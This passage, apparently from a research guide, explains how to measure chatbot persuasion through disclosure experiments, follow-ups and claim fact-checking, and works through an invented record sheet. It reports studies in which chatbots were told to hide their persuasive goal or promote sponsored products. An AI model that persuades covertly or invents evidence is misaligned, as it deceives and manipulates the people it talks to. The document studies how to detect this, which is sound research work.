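Disclosure itself can also persuade people. One group in the book experiment knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw "Sponsored" labels on them. The explanation told this group little that was new, but they too were 5.0 points less likely to keep their books afterwards. The debriefing by Costello and colleagues combined a written admission with a rebuttal, and left misled participants believing a conspiracy theory less than they had at the start. Participants gave no rating between the two parts, so we don't know how much each contributed.

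Telling people in advance how a chatbot has been instructed to persuade them also has a strong effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy using facts and evidence. Without a label, their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a label disclosing that the content was AI-generated, it rose by 13.1 points, which is unsurprising because nearly everyone already knew this. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, their support rose by only 6.3 points.

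The half of the change that disappeared doesn't measure manipulation. The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, and some of its evidence was presumably sound. People who saw the instructions argued back more and may have rejected good points along with bad ones. A fairer test would give a similar disclosure to people who had talked to an honest persuader and compare how much of the change survived in each group.

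Disclosure also has a downside for participants. In the experiment with on-screen flags for manipulative tactics, Smith and colleagues found that trust in AI in general had fallen by the end, both among people who saw the flags and among those who didn't. Some of that distrust may be healthy, but participants also apply it to systems that weren't in the study.

### Asking again later

A follow-up weeks later lets researchers tell a passing reaction from a lasting change of opinion. It requires paying participants a second time and accepting that some won't return. It also requires a comparison group that returns, because opinions drift in the meantime.

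Estimates of how much of a persuasive effect lasts vary widely. In the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The comparison with expert persuaders by Hackenburg and colleagues found that much less remained after five to ten months. The two studies used different models, so these figures don't show how a single effect declines over time.

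Other effects hardly faded. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot moved people's moral judgments in the direction it argued for. On the study's index of persuasion, the chatbot scored 0.107 higher than a neutral conversation immediately afterwards and 0.128 higher two weeks later. Only about 45 people took part in the follow-up, and the second result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people in a study where an AI-led conversation that encouraged reflection raised scores for intellectual humility. The gain over the comparison group was the same after 14 days.

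One conversation pushed people towards a chosen verdict and the other asked them to reflect, yet both changes lasted at least two weeks. How long a change lasts therefore doesn't show how it was produced. Dana could believe in Message B's invented report for the rest of her life if nobody checks the archive. The effect of a sound argument can fade sooner, because people forget the evidence or hear a good reply. Researchers should ask at follow-up whether the person has heard a good reply, because a change that has survived one means more.

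### Checking the claims

Checking facts is the most direct way to distinguish Messages A and B, and it needs no participants. Costello and colleagues automated this for their conspiracy experiments. One language model split each reply into separate factual claims, kept those concrete enough to verify (12 or 13 of the roughly 35 in a typical GPT-4o conversation), and marked which of them supported the chatbot's side. A second model, with web access, scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring below 40 as false.

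The result depends on what the checker can find. If the town keeps its inspection reports on paper, a web search will find neither A's report nor B's, and a poorly designed system will mark both as false. The record therefore needs a third verdict, "could not verify", and someone may need to check the archive in person.

Checking each claim separately also misses the false conclusion of Message D, which quotes a real but outdated report. Checking only the conclusion would miss the false claim in Message B, because the supports really are corroded. A coder should therefore record the truth of the claims and the truth of the conclusion separately. Costello and colleagues call these "local" and "global" truth, and suggest that the two may be only weakly related.

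### A record sheet for Dana's messages

Suppose a researcher asks Dana how strongly she supports removing the bridge, from 0 to 100. She answers before reading a message, just after reading it, and again after learning how its author wrote it and why. With invented ratings, the sheet for the three messages might look like this:

| | A: true report | B: invented report | C: guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
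| Tactic, from the wording | Appeal to evidence | Appeal to evidence | Guilt appeal |
| Outcome | 20 → 60 | 20 → 60 | 20 → 20 |
| Accuracy of the claims | True: the report is in the archive | False: no such report | Nothing to check |
| Accuracy of the conclusion about the supports | True | True | None stated |
| Endorsement after disclosure | 58 | 25 | No change to endorse |

A and B match in the first two rows and differ in the third. Each message gained 40 points, of which 38 remain after disclosure for A and five for B. But suppose the researcher also tells Dana about the real report, which found the same corrosion. Her support for removing the bridge might go back to 60, and B would then differ from A only in the accuracy of its claims. The result therefore depends partly on what the researcher discloses, so the sheet should include the exact words of the disclosure.

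For C, only the tactic row shows a problem, and coders may disagree about whether the appeal to guilt was fair. The sheet has no row for the truth gap because it describes a persuader rather than a single message and takes many conversations to measure.

Anyone with the transcript can fill in the tactic and accuracy rows years later, as long as the evidence still exists, but someone has to ask Dana at the time to fill in outcome and endorsement. A company that saves its chatbot's conversations therefore also needs to question at least a sample of users while the conversations are recent.
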